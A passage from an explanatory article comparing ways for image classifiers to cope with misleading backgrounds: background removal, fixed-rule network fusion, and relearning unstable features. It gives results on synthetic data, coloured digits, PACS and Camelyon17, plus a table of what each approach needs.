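On the synthetic data, relearning came close to the best possible accuracy of 90%, even though the assumption was violated. This may be because the violation was weak in the test setting. On handwritten digits with a misleading colour, its accuracy was 88.1%, compared with about 70% for predictors that relied on shape. The gains on PACS were only 2 to 3 points, and on Camelyon17, a medical dataset, the method did no better than well-tuned alternatives.

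None of these tests swaps the scenery behind an object, so they give only indirect evidence about backgrounds. In real scenes, stable and unstable features are also harder to separate than shape and colour. The researchers think the need for a stable, calibrated predictor is perhaps the greatest obstacle to using the method.

### What each approach needs

Removing the background and relearning its meaning place different demands on a developer, and fusion falls between them.

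| Approach | Masks or rectangles in use | Varied training settings | Unlabelled pictures from the new setting | If the background reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Yes | No | No | No effect if the mask is correct |
| Combine networks by a fixed rule | Yes | Needed to choose the rule well | No | More errors, mainly on unclear objects |
| Relearn unstable features | No | Yes | Yes | Can use the new meaning |

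Eastwood and colleagues need several training settings because their program identifies stable features by finding those that one predictor can use equally well in every setting. If every training picture came from the same forest, the scenery could look as stable as the bird. A mask could supply the stable features instead, if the developer had good reason to think that the object's relationship with the label would hold.

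The amount of data from each new setting also matters. A camera trap may record thousands of unlabelled pictures against the same rocks and trees, which is enough for a program to learn what that background indicates. When a person photographs a mushroom with a phone, the program may have only that one picture from the setting. It then has to identify the species from the mushroom itself or from context that there is already good reason to trust, or else give no species name.
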